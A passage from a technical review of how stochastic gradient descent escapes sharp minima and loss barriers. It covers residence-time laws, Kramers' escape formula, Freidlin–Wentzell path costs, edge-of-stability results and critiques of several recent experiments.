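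Curvature has a much weaker effect if the noise variance is proportional to it. Then s stays nearly constant, and curvature affects the exit time mainly through the factor 1/ln(1/a), which is about 1/(ηλ). The iterate leaves a well with ten times the curvature and the same radius roughly ten times as fast, because its displacement fluctuates more quickly. Halving the radius from 4s to 2s makes the exit more than 200 times as fast.

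### In an unstable well: a logarithmic number of steps

When |a| is above 1, each update enlarges the displacement. At the top of a ridge with ηλ = −0.1, a is 1.1. The residence time is the same at a minimum with ηλ = 2.1, where a is −1.1 and the iterate jumps from side to side.

Noise matters mostly at the start, because an iterate exactly at the minimum needs a first push. Writing out the recursion gives

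z(t) ≈ aᵗ·W, where W = σ·(ξ(0)/a + ξ(1)/a² + …)

The first few dozen random steps largely determine W, and later ones hardly change it. Its standard deviation is s₀ = σ/√(a² − 1), which acts as a typical starting displacement. Setting |a|ᵗ·s₀ equal to R gives a residence time of about

log(R/s₀)/log|a|

For σ = 0.01, a = 1.1 and R = 1, s₀ is 0.022 and the formula gives 40 steps. The true average is about 47, because W is sometimes close to zero and the iterate then takes longer to leave. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use an upper bound of the same logarithmic form for sharp, unstable wells. Its constant depends on how far |a| is above 1. At |a| = 1.001, the iterate needs about 2,100 steps to travel the same distance.

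| \|a\| | R | Simple formula | Residence time after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^43 | about 4 × 10^44 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | does not apply | about 168 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | about 10,117 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | about 112 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 40 | about 47 |

Noise affects the exit time very differently under the three laws. Halving σ at R = 1 adds about seven steps in the unstable well and quadruples the time on level ground. In the stable well, it raises the exponent from 99.5 to 398. Quadrupling the batch size halves σ, so a larger batch can keep an iterate in a stable well but barely delays its exit from an unstable one.

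Momentum changes which wells are unstable. Liu and colleagues show that, with momentum parameter m, an iterate can settle into a stable spread only if ηλ is below 2(1 + m). In their simulations with ηλ = 2.75, where plain SGD would have diverged, the spread stayed finite once m was above 0.375. How often real networks reach the unstable regime depends on how their curvature changes during training.

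### Descent on a smoothed loss

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, explain the escape from narrow basins without calculating a residence time. They split each SGD update into two parts and look at the point between them. Let x be the current parameters and ω the gradient noise. The noiseless part of the update leads to y = x − η∇L(x), and the noise then moves the iterate to y − ηω. The next noiseless part uses the gradient at that displaced point. Averaged over the noise, the movement from one intermediate point to the next is

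y → y − η∇L̃(y), where L̃(y) = average over ω of L(y − ηω)

On average, the intermediate points therefore follow gradient descent on L̃, whose value at each point is the loss averaged over the places where one noisy step could land.

This averaging removes features narrower than the step. Suppose a smooth loss has a regular ripple added to it, with distance w between crests. Averaging over Gaussian displacements of standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−2π²σ²/w²). If w = 2σ, each dip has a radius of σ and keeps less than 1 per cent of its depth, compared with 82 per cent if w = 10σ. Where the smooth loss slopes, the weakened ripple may no longer create any minima, because the smooth loss is steeper at every point than the remaining ripple.

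To turn this into a theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the smoothed loss has a target point x* towards which its downhill direction always points, at least roughly. In symbols, for some constant c > 0 and every intermediate point y in the region considered,

⟨−∇L̃(y), x* − y⟩ ≥ c·|x* − y|²

This condition is called one-point strong convexity. The original loss may have many other minima, as long as the averaging removes their effect. If the noise also never exceeds r in length and the learning rate η is low enough, then with probability at least one half the intermediate points come close to x* and stay there for a chosen number of further steps. Their squared distance from x* is then at most of the order of ηr²/c, times a logarithm of that number of steps. Like s² for constant gradient noise, this bound rises with the learning rate and the noise variance and falls with the strength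 of the pull, c.

The theorem requires a learning rate η below 1/(2L), c/L² and 1/(2c), where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the original loss, including its narrow dips, and c is the strength of the smoothed pull. The first condition already rules out linear instability, so the theorem concerns escape by noise alone. If L = 100 and c = 1, η must be below 0.0001. But η must also be high enough for ηω to span the dips, since otherwise the averaging does not remove them. Very sharp dips require a low η, so the gradient noise ω must be large for ηω to span them.

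Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the trade-off on a spiky one-dimensional function, with 100 runs at each noise level. Without noise, the runs stopped in many different local minima. With a little noise, a few still ended in bad minima. With moderate noise, all reached a region around the target, most within 1.5 units of it. With too much noise, the iterate moved like a random walk. Restarting from the region around the target with less noise brought the runs closer, which is one reason to lower the learning rate during training.

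They also looked for one-point convexity in two image classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, each trained five times for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The downhill direction had a positive component towards the final parameters at the start of every epoch, except for some early ones when DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-10. The component was also positive, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.5, about the length of the longest SGD step. A VGG network with about a million parameters did not show this pattern.

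These measurements fit the theorem's condition, but they are weak evidence that smoothing removed any basins. The gradient already pointed the right way before averaging, so the runs may not have met any narrow basins. Each run was also measured against its own end point, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained 50 copies of smaller networks from a shared starting phase and compared the gradients with the end points of all the runs. Nearly every component was positive, although the end points were at least 40 units apart. A landscape that slopes the same way for all 50 runs would produce this result, whether or not it contains narrow dips.

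The smoothing view also sets a stricter test for escape than the recursion does, because the basin's radius is compared with σ, the size of one noisy step, rather than with s, the distance that builds up over many steps. When a = 0.99, s is seven times σ. A basin with a radius of 5σ would then keep most of its depth under one step of smoothing, but the iterate would leave it after a few dozen steps.

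### More than one direction

The iterate can leave the basin in any direction, but it usually leaves in the one with the smallest R/s, because the exit time grows exponentially with (R/s)². Jung's theorem covers a region bounded by two parallel edges in any number of dimensions. The exponent is again R²/2s², where s is now the hovering radius measured across the region.

Jung simulated a two-dimensional case, with 100 runs at each noise level. As the standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.12 to 0.05, the average exit time rose from about 84 steps to about six million. Even at the lowest noise level, the average was around nine times the value of the exponential alone, so the law can predict how the exit time grows at noise levels where it still underestimates the number of steps.

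An iterate leaves a basin sooner when it can escape along many similar directions. With a = 0.99 and R = 4s, it takes about 100,000 steps to leave along one direction, but only about 1,000 when there are 100 independent directions of this kind.

How long the iterate stays also depends on the basin's shape. The total distance from the minimum in d similar directions is typically s√d, which for σ = 0.01 and a = 0.99 reaches 1 at about 200 directions. With that many directions, the iterate soon drifts out of a ball of radius 1, but it stays for more than 10^41 steps in a box whose sides are at a distance of 1 in each direction. A single radius therefore describes a high-dimensional basin poorly unless it comes with a direction.

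### Noise that depends on position

The recursion assumes that σ is the same throughout the basin, but SGD noise often grows with the loss. Suppose the variance of the random displacement is σ² + b²z², so that b sets how quickly the noise grows with distance. The equation for V then gives

s² = σ²/(1 − a² − b²)

Liu and colleagues note that their general result also allows such noise, as long as a stable spread exists. With a = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, setting b = 0.1 increases s from 0.071 to 0.10. Above b = 0.141, s is not finite, even though descent without noise is stable in the well.

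When b is above zero, large displacements are also more common than under a Gaussian with the same s, so exp(R²/2s²) can greatly overestimate the residence time.

### Basins that are not parabolas

A parabola gets steeper all the way to its edge, but a smooth basin levels off as it approaches a pass, so the noise has less pull to overcome near the edge. A basin shaped like one period of a cosine, with the same radius and the same curvature at the bottom, is only about 41 per cent as high as the parabola. For small steps, the exponent falls in the same proportion. In the example with a = 0.99 and R = 1, it drops from 99.5 to about 40, and the exponential drops from 10^43 to between 10^17 and 10^18. The residence time therefore depends on the shape of the basin as well as its radius and the curvature at the minimum.

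*Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes* (Högnäs and Jung, 2019) extends the method to such cases by replacing a·z with a nonlinear function of z, and gives upper bounds on the exit time in the limit of small noise. The most likely exit path still determines the bound, but its probability depends on the pull at every point along it.

The edge of a basin is also less definite than in the model, which measures time only until the first crossing. Where a smooth pass separates two basins, the gradient is close to zero on both sides of the edge, so an iterate that has just crossed may drift back. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues therefore treat their parabolic model as a local test of whether a basin can hold the iterate, not as a description of where it goes next.

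## How long does it take noise to carry an iterate over a loss barrier?

The average time to cross a barrier grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the strength of the noise. However, the strength of gradient noise changes as the iterate climbs, and the main theories of escape describe that change differently. These theories deal with smooth basins rather than parabolic wells.

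### Kramers' escape time

The physicist Hendrik Kramers derived the standard formula in 1940 to explain the speed of chemical reactions. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the attempts to prove it, which did not fully succeed until 2004.

Take a single direction x, with a minimum at a and a pass at b. The steps are small and the noise has the same strength everywhere. Its temperature is T = σ²/2η, which for SGD equals ηC/2B. Now imagine many independent runs in this basin, and let P(x) be their density at x. Descent moves runs downhill, while noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones. The net current of runs towards the pass is

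J = −L′(x)·P(x) − T·P′(x)

If escape is slow, the runs have time to settle into the Gibbs distribution inside the basin. Near the bottom this is a Gaussian with variance T/λ_a, where λ_a is the curvature there, so the number of runs in the basin is

N = P(a)·√(2πT/λ_a)

In a steady flow, J is the same at every point on the way out. Multiplying the equation for J by exp(L/T) turns its right-hand side into a single derivative. Integrating from a to a point beyond the pass, where there are hardly any runs, then gives

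J·∫ exp(L(x)/T) dx = T·P(a)·exp(L(a)/T)

Nearly all of the integral comes from the top of the pass, where the loss has a negative curvature λ_b. Its value is about exp(L(b)/T)·√(2πT/|λ_b|). The average escape time τ is the number of runs in the basin divided by the current out of it:

τ = N/J = 2π/√(λ_a·|λ_b|) · exp(ΔL/T)

Here ΔL = L(b) − L(a) is the loss barrier. Time is measured as learning rate times steps, so the number of steps is τ/η. If both curvatures have magnitude 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, a barrier of 5T takes about 93,000 steps to cross and a barrier of 10T takes about 14 million. Doubling the batch size halves T, so a barrier that was 5T becomes 10T.

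With many directions, the formula becomes

τ = (2π/|λ_b|) · √(|det H_b|/det H_a) · exp(ΔL/T)

where H_a and H_b are the Hessians at the minimum and the pass, λ_b is now the one negative eigenvalue of H_b, and a determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. As Berglund notes, a pass that is broad from side to side shortens the wait. The curvatures affect only the factor in front of the exponential.

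### The cost of a path

Around 1970, the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell generalised the exponent to noise that varies with direction and position. They assign a cost to every path φ(t) that the iterate might take. Without noise, the iterate would move with velocity −∇L, so the noise has to supply the difference between that and the path's velocity φ̇. For SGD, the cost is

I(φ) = ½ ∫ (φ̇ + ∇L)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ̇ + ∇L) dt

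The inverse covariance C⁻¹ makes a push cheap in a noisy direction and expensive in a quiet one. When η/B is small, the probability of following the path is about exp(−(B/η)·I). Let V be the lowest cost of any path from the minimum to the edge of the basin. The escape time then grows as

exp(B·V/η)

Berglund sketches the proof. Over a long enough window of time, an iterate leaves with probability of about exp(−B·V/η). If it doesn't leave, it falls back towards the minimum and starts again, so the average number of windows it needs is one divided by that probability. The wait is also memoryless, meaning that an iterate that has already stayed for a long time is no closer to leaving.

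In one direction, the cheapest way out is again noiseless descent run backwards, and its cost is

V = 2 ∫ L′(x)/C(x) dx, from a to b

This integral adds up the rise in loss, dividing each small increment by the noise variance at that point. If C is constant, V = 2ΔL/C, which gives Kramers' exponent. Other choices of C(x) give the other escape laws.

Freidlin and Wentzell worked with continuous motion. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) extends their theory to discrete SGD steps, unbounded parameter spaces and more general noise. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate how long SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum through a series of such escapes. The theory leaves out the factor in front of the exponential. Bouchet and Reygner calculate this factor for motion without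 detailed balance in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015).

### Noise proportional to curvature

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, assume that the mini-batch noise has covariance H/B, as the Fisher identity suggests. The temperature along the escape direction is then ηλ_a/2B near the minimum and η|λ_b|/2B near the pass. They repeat Kramers' calculation with these two temperatures and obtain

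τ = (2π/|λ_b|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( α/λ_a + (1 − α)/|λ_b| ) ]

Here λ_a and λ_b are the curvatures along the escape direction at the minimum and at the pass, respectively. The fraction of the barrier that the iterate climbs at the temperature of the minimum is α, which lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the path, and the theory does not determine its value.

A change of coordinates shows why curvature now appears in the exponent. Squeeze a landscape f horizontally, so that L(θ) = f(√k·θ). Every curvature becomes k times as high, every distance shrinks by a factor of √k, and the barriers stay the same. In the coordinates φ = √k·θ, the SGD update is

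φ ← φ − kη·(mini-batch gradient of f at φ)

This is SGD on the original landscape with k times the learning rate, and therefore k times the temperature. If the exponent was 20, doubling all the curvatures reduces it to 10, and the iterate escapes about 44,000 times as fast. If the noise is instead isotropic and injected at a fixed temperature, the same change of coordinates speeds up the motion by a factor of k but leaves the temperature unchanged, so doubling the curvatures only halves the wait. Xie and colleagues therefore conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, and isotropic noise only polynomially.

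A polynomial preference can still be strong in many dimensions. If a minimum becomes twice as sharp in 100 directions while the pass stays the same, the square root of det H_a in Kramers' formula rises by a factor of 2⁵⁰. An iterate driven by isotropic noise then escapes about 10¹⁵ times as fast.

The exponential preference also depends on comparing wells with equal barriers, because a sharper well with the same barrier is narrower. In a parabolic well, the curvature cancels and the exponent 2BΔL/(ηλ) becomes BR²/η, as in the earlier residence-time law.

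Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, use Freidlin–Wentzell theory to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that SGD has settled into a long-run distribution. Their exponent is proportional to ΔL/√λ, where Xie and colleagues have ΔL/λ near the minimum. The exponents differ because Ibayashi and Imaizumi's action for a path contains C^(−1/2) instead of the standard C⁻¹. With the standard action, their assumptions also give ΔL/λ.

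The weakest part of Xie and colleagues' formula is its treatment of the noise between the minimum and the pass. The curvature changes from positive to negative along the way, so it must be zero somewhere. If the noise were proportional to the curvature's magnitude along the whole path, it would vanish at that point and V would be infinite. The formula avoids this by using only two temperatures, but real gradient noise doesn't follow the curvature that closely.

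### The escape experiments

The formula also assumes that the loss is close to parabolic around the minimum and the pass, that runs settle inside the basin before they leave, and that the barrier is high compared with the temperature. Xie and colleagues suggest a barrier at least six times the temperature. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, ΔL/λ must then be above 0.00023, which in a parabola means a radius above about 0.022.

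Xie and colleagues tested the formula with 100 runs at each setting. Some runs used a ten-dimensional test function with several known minima, and ended when the iterate reached the boundary of its valley. The others used small networks, mostly with ten units per hidden layer, on four tabular datasets. For these, the researchers trained each network to fit its data, then counted the steps until any parameter had moved by more than 0.05. Escape took between about 50 and 100,000 steps. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in the batch size, in 1/η and in 1/k, as the formula predicts. With injected isotropic noise, the escape rate was proportional to k.

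These results confirm that the wait depends exponentially on B/η, but they test the role of sharpness less directly. Xie and colleagues varied sharpness by squeezing the landscape, which also brings the boundary closer. On the test function, the change of coordinates makes squeezing equivalent to raising the learning rate, so the tests of sharpness and learning rate are not independent. In the network runs, the limit of 0.05 marks a small box around the starting point, which might not extend as far as any pass. A plain parabola would give the same straight lines, since its exponent is BR²/η.

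### Noise that grows with the loss

For squared error, the noise covariance near a minimum is about 2L·H/B, so the noise gets stronger as the iterate climbs. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* derives an escape time from this relation. With C(x) = 2λ_a·L(x), the path cost is

V = (1/λ_a) ∫ L′(x)/L(x) dx = (1/λ_a) · ln(L_b/L_a)

where L_a and L_b are the losses at the minimum and the pass. The exponential of a logarithm is a power, so the wait grows as a power of the ratio L_b/L_a. The full result is

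τ = 2π/√(λ_a·|λ_b|) · (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηλ_a) + 1 − n/2)

where n is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum. The derivation measures time on a clock that runs faster where the loss is higher. On that clock the noise has constant strength and the iterate descends ln L, so Kramers' method applies with ln L in place of L.

According to this formula, an iterate never leaves a minimum where the loss is zero, whereas a law with constant noise wrongly gives a finite escape time. The formula also implies that minima with more steep directions are easier to leave. Stronger noise near the pass spreads the iterates sideways in each of these directions, which widens the outward flow. The paper finds that the minimum is unstable once n exceeds 2(B/(ηλ_a) + 1).

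The paper tested the power law by measuring how long the loss took to reach a chosen multiple of its value at the minimum, averaged over 100 runs. In linear regression, the times followed the predicted power, including its dependence on the number of dimensions. The second test used a network with 7,861 parameters, and a largest curvature of 95.6, that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The times again fitted a power law. The best match was n = 9, while the estimate from the Hessian was about 10, so this test involved some fitting. Neither experiment required the iterate to cross a pass.

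For cross-entropy, by contrast, the same paper's measurements showed noise variance roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training, but to the square of the loss once the loss was very low. If the square law held all the way to the pass, V would be proportional to 1/L_a − 1/L_b, so the exponent could never exceed a limit set by the loss at the minimum, however high the barrier.

### The two laws on one example

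Huang and Deng present the barrier in L and the barrier in ln L as alternative accounts of escape. The three basins below compare these accounts. Each basin has a barrier of 0.5 and one steep direction, with a curvature of 20 at the minimum and −20 at the pass. The learning rate is 0.01 and the batch size is 2, so B/(ηλ_a) = 10.

| Loss at minimum | Loss at pass | Steps to escape, Xie and colleagues | Steps to escape, power law |
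|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 690,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 690,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 690,000 | 2.7 × 10¹² |

In the middle row, both laws give the same noise at the minimum, because 2L·H equals H when the loss is 0.5. The power law still gives an escape about 15 times as fast, since the noise variance doubles on the way up. In the other two rows, the noise at the minimum differs as well. The fit doesn't affect the escape time under the law of Xie and colleagues, but under the power law the iterate leaves a poorly fitting minimum quickly and is practically stuck in a well-fitting one, even though the barrier is the same height.

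Both laws make ln τ linear in B/η, apart from small corrections, so finding a straight line when only B/η varies does not show which law holds. To distinguish them, an experiment would have to compare basins with equal barriers but different losses at the bottom. Both laws also assume Gaussian noise, and noise with rare large jumps would lead to a different law.

### A barrier experiment in a small linear network

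Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested Kramers' law on a network whose loss barrier they could calculate. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after progress on the training data has stalled. They propose that the delay is the time noise takes to carry the network over a barrier.

Their network has three linear layers and 170 parameters. It has two patterns to learn, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. The loss includes a penalty β on the squared weights, which creates the barrier. The network's output for a pattern depends on the product of three weights, one from each layer. When all three are small, increasing them raises the penalty more than it improves the fit, so the loss must rise before it can fall.

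Ersoy and Wiesner trapped networks in a state that had learned only the stronger pattern, then continued training at β = 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64, a trapped network took about 5,500 epochs to learn the weaker pattern, compared with about 10 for a network that started from random weights. They then measured the escape time τ at five learning rates η from 0.0005 to 0.005, with the batch size B still at 64 and 50 runs per rate. A plot of ln τ against B/η was close to a straight line (R² = 0.991). From its slope they calculated a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about 50 times the 0.003 they give for the lowest path out.

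The straight line is weaker evidence than its R² suggests, because Kramers' time must be divided by η to get a number of steps. Even without a barrier, a process that takes 1/η steps would give an R² of 0.91 at these five learning rates. The line is also hard to reconcile with the first experiment. The exponent should be 160 times as large at a learning rate of 0.0005 as at 0.08, so a barrier high enough to cause a long delay at 0.08 would make escape at 0.0005 far too slow to observe.

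### Where the factor of 50 could come from

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the other 169 directions. In Kramers' formula for many directions, these contribute the ratio of determinants:

ln τ = constant + ½ · (sum of ln(curvature at pass/curvature at trap)) + ΔL/T

They multiply the sum by T and count the product as part of an effective barrier. To get ln τ, they divide that barrier by T, which cancels the multiplication, so the sum adds the same amount to ln τ at every temperature. The sum therefore moves the line up or down but cannot change its slope, and they calculated the barrier from the slope.

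The term also has the wrong sign for their purpose. They argue that the pass is broader than the trap, which makes the sum negative and shortens the wait, as Berglund's review confirms, but their definition of the effective barrier reverses this sign.

The figure of 0.003 is doubtful. Solving Ersoy and Wiesner's equations for β = 0.32 and a pattern strength of 0.8 puts the pass at a learned strength of about 0.09, not the 0.41 they report, and gives a barrier of about 0.028. That reduces the gap from a factor of 50 to about 5. The same equations also give the state without the weaker pattern a slightly lower total loss than the state with it, although Ersoy and Wiesner describe the state with it as the global minimum. The equations may therefore not describe the trained network accurately.

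An error in the temperature could account for the rest. The slope gives only the ratio of the barrier to the temperature, so overestimating T inflates the barrier by the same factor. Ersoy and Wiesner estimated the scale of T from the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in all 170 directions, but escape along one direction depends mainly on the noise in that direction. If the noise were isotropic, the trace would be 170 times too large, so a factor of 5 or even 50 is plausible. Such an error would not affect the straightness of the line. Measuring the noise along the escape path would test this explanation, and varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would remove the problem with the units of time.

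### Six training settings that do not act as a temperature

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports evidence to the contrary. Dong trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, on sequences in which some tokens depend on a combination of several earlier ones. The networks' accuracy stayed near chance for a while and then rose sharply.

Dong counts a source of noise as a temperature only if it acts like a heat bath, with the same strength in every direction and in every state of the network. All six training settings failed this test: mini-batch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout (which randomly switches off units), weight decay (which shrinks the weights), and combinations of these adjusted for the speed of training. The power of the noise differed between networks that had learned the task and networks still on the plateau, by a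 factor of 2.5 for mini-batch noise and 72 for dropout.

Gradient noise was bound to fail this test because it varies with direction and position. The failure rules out Kramers' formula with a single temperature, but under Freidlin–Wentzell theory, such noise can still carry an iterate over a barrier. Dong's result for the learning rate is more damaging. After adjusting for the faster pace of training, Dong found that a higher learning rate did not help in crossing a barrier and made the results up to 60 times worse. On a harder version of the task, however, adding a moderate amount of isotropic noise directly to the weights shortened the wait by 23 to 41 per cent.

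On the hardest tasks, the waiting times were nearly memoryless, as they are for escape over a barrier. Memoryless waits are therefore not enough to show that a training setting acts as a temperature.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that matters for escape:

| | Ersoy and Wiesner | Dong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Linear, 170 parameters | Two-layer transformer |
| Optimiser | Plain SGD | AdamW |
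| Loss | Squared error plus a penalty on the weights | Cross-entropy |
| Starting point | A trap behind a barrier they calculated | A plateau with no measured loss barrier |
| Test | Escape time against learning rate | Whether each setting acts as a heat bath |

Learning rate and batch size do not set the noise under AdamW the way they do under plain SGD. Whether the optimiser starts on a plateau or behind a barrier may matter even more. On a plateau, the network has to learn from a weak gradient signal that noise can hide, so more noise would lengthen the wait, whereas at a barrier it should shorten it.

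*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports this pattern in networks with a recurrent memory, some of which stay at chance performance for a long time. It estimates that a 1 per cent increase in gradient noise was associated with a fall of about 1.65 per cent in the rate of escape.

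## Can SGD reach flatter regions without crossing a barrier?

SGD can reach flatter regions in two ways that don't require a rare climb over a barrier. The first is linear instability, which mini-batch noise can cause even at minima where full-batch descent is stable. The second is drift along a valley of connected minima, where persistent noise can slowly move the iterate, often towards lower curvature.

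### When noise makes a minimum unstable

Full-batch descent multiplies a displacement z by 1 − ηλ at each step, so a minimum is stable only if λ < 2/η. Mini-batches lower this limit because the curvature differs from one batch to the next. Suppose the network can fit every example exactly, so that all examples share a minimum at z = 0. Let h be the curvature of the loss on one mini-batch, with average λ. An update then multiplies z by 1 − ηh, and the average of z² changes by the factor

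average of (1 − ηh)² = (1 − ηλ)² + η²·Var(h)

This factor is at most one only if

λ + Var(h)/λ ≤ 2/η

For example, let one example in ten have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none, so λ = 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full-batch limit is 20, and full-batch descent would reach the minimum in one step. Var(h) is 900/B, so the stricter condition is 10 + 90/B ≤ 20, which fails for batches smaller than nine. With batches of four, the average of z² grows by a factor of 2.25 per step. Rare batches can dominate this average, so with batches of eight it grows by 12.5 per cent per step even though most runs converge.

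*The alignment property of SGD noise* derives a similar condition for many parameters. The noise in one step raises the expected loss by ½η²Tr(HC)/B, and for squared error C is roughly 2L·H. The rise is therefore about η²L‖H‖²/B, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the rise exceeds the current loss L, the expected loss must grow, so a stable minimum has to satisfy

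‖H‖ ≤ √B/η

The proof requires only a lower bound μ₀ on the alignment factor Tr(HC)/(2L‖H‖²), not the exact relation C = 2L·H, and the limit then becomes √(B/μ₀)/η. In a convolutional network, the measured factor fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold, so the limit hardly loosens in larger networks. Under isotropic noise of the same total variance, the limit does loosen as networks grow.

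This bound accounts only for gradient noise, so it is stricter than the full-batch limit of 2/η only when there are enough steep directions. If k directions share the same curvature λ, the bound is λ ≤ √(B/k)/η. With k = 100 and a batch size of B = 25, λ can be at most 0.5/η, a quarter of the full-batch limit.

Above the limit, the expected loss grows by at least a constant factor per step, so the exit time depends on the logarithm of the starting loss, as in the unstable well. In the paper's experiments, full-batch descent ran almost to convergence at a sharp minimum before SGD took over at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable without noise, so only the noise could drive the iterate out. The loss became high within ten steps in all four small models, including a fully connected and a convolutional network. SGD also left the minimum exponentially fast in two large image classifiers,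 VGG-19 and ResNet-110. Noise of fixed size could not have done this, since it raises the expected loss at most linearly with time. The experiments show that SGD leaves sharp minima quickly, but they didn't track where the iterates settled.

### Training at the edge

Training by itself can bring a network to the stability limit. Under full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise during training, which is called progressive sharpening. It stops rising near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovers there while the loss keeps falling. This regime is called the edge of stability. Under SGD, the largest eigenvalue levels off at a lower value, and smaller batches lower it further.

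Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle near 2/η under SGD. If ĝ and Ĥ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one mini-batch, then

batch sharpness = (average of ĝᵀĤĝ) / (average of |ĝ|²)

A step of −ηĝ changes the loss on its own mini-batch by −η|ĝ|² + ½η²ĝᵀĤĝ, if that loss is quadratic. On average, the change is positive exactly when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano tracked batch sharpness in a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14, trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. It rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tested.

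Noise makes SGD oscillate at any learning rate, so oscillation alone does not show that a run has reached its stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the learning rate or batch size in the middle of training. If the oscillation comes only from noise, a higher learning rate widens it and the run soon settles again. At the stability limit, the same change triggers a "catapult", in which the loss spikes, the iterate moves to a flatter region, and batch sharpness returns to the new 2/η. Catapults occurred only if batch sharpness had reached 2/η before the change. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian was below both the old and the new limit, so full-batch instability cannot explain them.

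Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that SGD diverges on parabolic losses if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin. This cannot hold in general. Suppose 90 per cent of examples have a curvature of 100 and the rest have a curvature of 1,000, all with the same minimum. With a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.0025, batch sharpness is 926 and 2/η is 800, yet the average squared displacement shrinks by 27 per cent per step. Batch sharpness is therefore better treated as an empirical marker of the limit, and the catapults are the stronger evidence.

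Momentum lowers the level at which batch sharpness settles when batches are small and raises it when they are large. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the level is near 2(1 − m)/η with small batches and near 2(1 + m)/η with large ones. At m = 0.9, the second level is 19 times the first. With small batches, momentum accumulates the noise and affects stability in the same way as raising the learning rate to η/(1 − m). With large batches, it damps the oscillation, which is the case Liu and colleagues' threshold describes. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between these two regimes.

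### The sharpness gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives a formula for how far the largest eigenvalue S stays below 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y = S − 2/η. Near the edge, a simplified version of the dynamics is

x ← −(1 + ηy)·x − ηζ

y ← y + η·(α − ½βx²)

Here ζ is the gradient noise along the steepest direction, with variance q. The coefficient α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises S, and β is the squared length of the gradient of S with respect to the parameters, excluding its component along the steepest direction.

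The term −½βx² stabilises the system. A displacement x adds ½Sx² to the loss, and descent reduces this partly by moving to parameters with a lower S. When S is above 2/η, the oscillation in x grows until it pushes S down. When S is below 2/η, the oscillation weakens and progressive sharpening raises S again. The two effects on S balance when the average of x² is 2α/β.

Noise adds η²q to the average of x² at every step. For that average to stay constant, the rest of the update must shrink it, so y has to be negative. Setting (1 + ηy)²x² + η²q equal to x² gives y ≈ −ηq/(2x²), and therefore

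S ≈ 2/η − ηβq/(4α)

Smaller batches raise q and widen the gap. The formula describes continuous pressure on sharpness while the loss is still falling, without a jump between basins.

The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They included a fully connected ReLU network as well as the convolutional network and the fully connected tanh network mentioned earlier. With batches of 50, the ReLU network's gap from the full-batch value was about 16, close to that of the tanh network. In the tanh network the gap shrank as B^(−1.27), whereas the theory predicts B^(−1). The measured noise variance shrank as B^(−1.21), which accounts for most of the difference. Because the predicted size of the gap is sensitive to how α is measured, the paper rescaled its prediction to match the measured gap at a batch size of 50. The experiments therefore support the predicted trend better than the predicted size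 of the gap.

Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law in batch size. Part of the disagreement may arise because they measured the gap from 2/η, while the later paper measured it from the full-batch plateau. In the tanh network, 2/η was 200, but sharpness settled at 207.8 with full-batch descent and 207.4 with batches of 1,000, so the gap measured from 2/η would be negative. Andreyev and Beneventano also found that sharpness depends on the history of the run, since lowering the learning rate midway led to a lower plateau than using the lower rate from the start. The formula can fit both plateaus only if α and β differ between the two runs.

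The formula depends only on the variance of the gradient along the steepest direction, so Gaussian noise with that variance should lower sharpness as much as minibatch noise does. But when Andreyev and Beneventano added either isotropic noise or independent noise for each parameter to full-batch descent, sharpness did not settle below 2/η. Randomly reweighting the examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient, did lower it. The artificial noise may have been too weak in the steepest direction. An experiment that matched the variances of the two kinds of noise in that direction would show whether variation in curvature is needed.

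### Drift along a valley

Drift can lower curvature far below the stability limit, provided low-loss paths connect the minima. Huang and Deng cite a proof that all global minima belong to one connected set in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out the case of a linear network with two weights, x and y, in sequence:

L = ½(xy − 1)²

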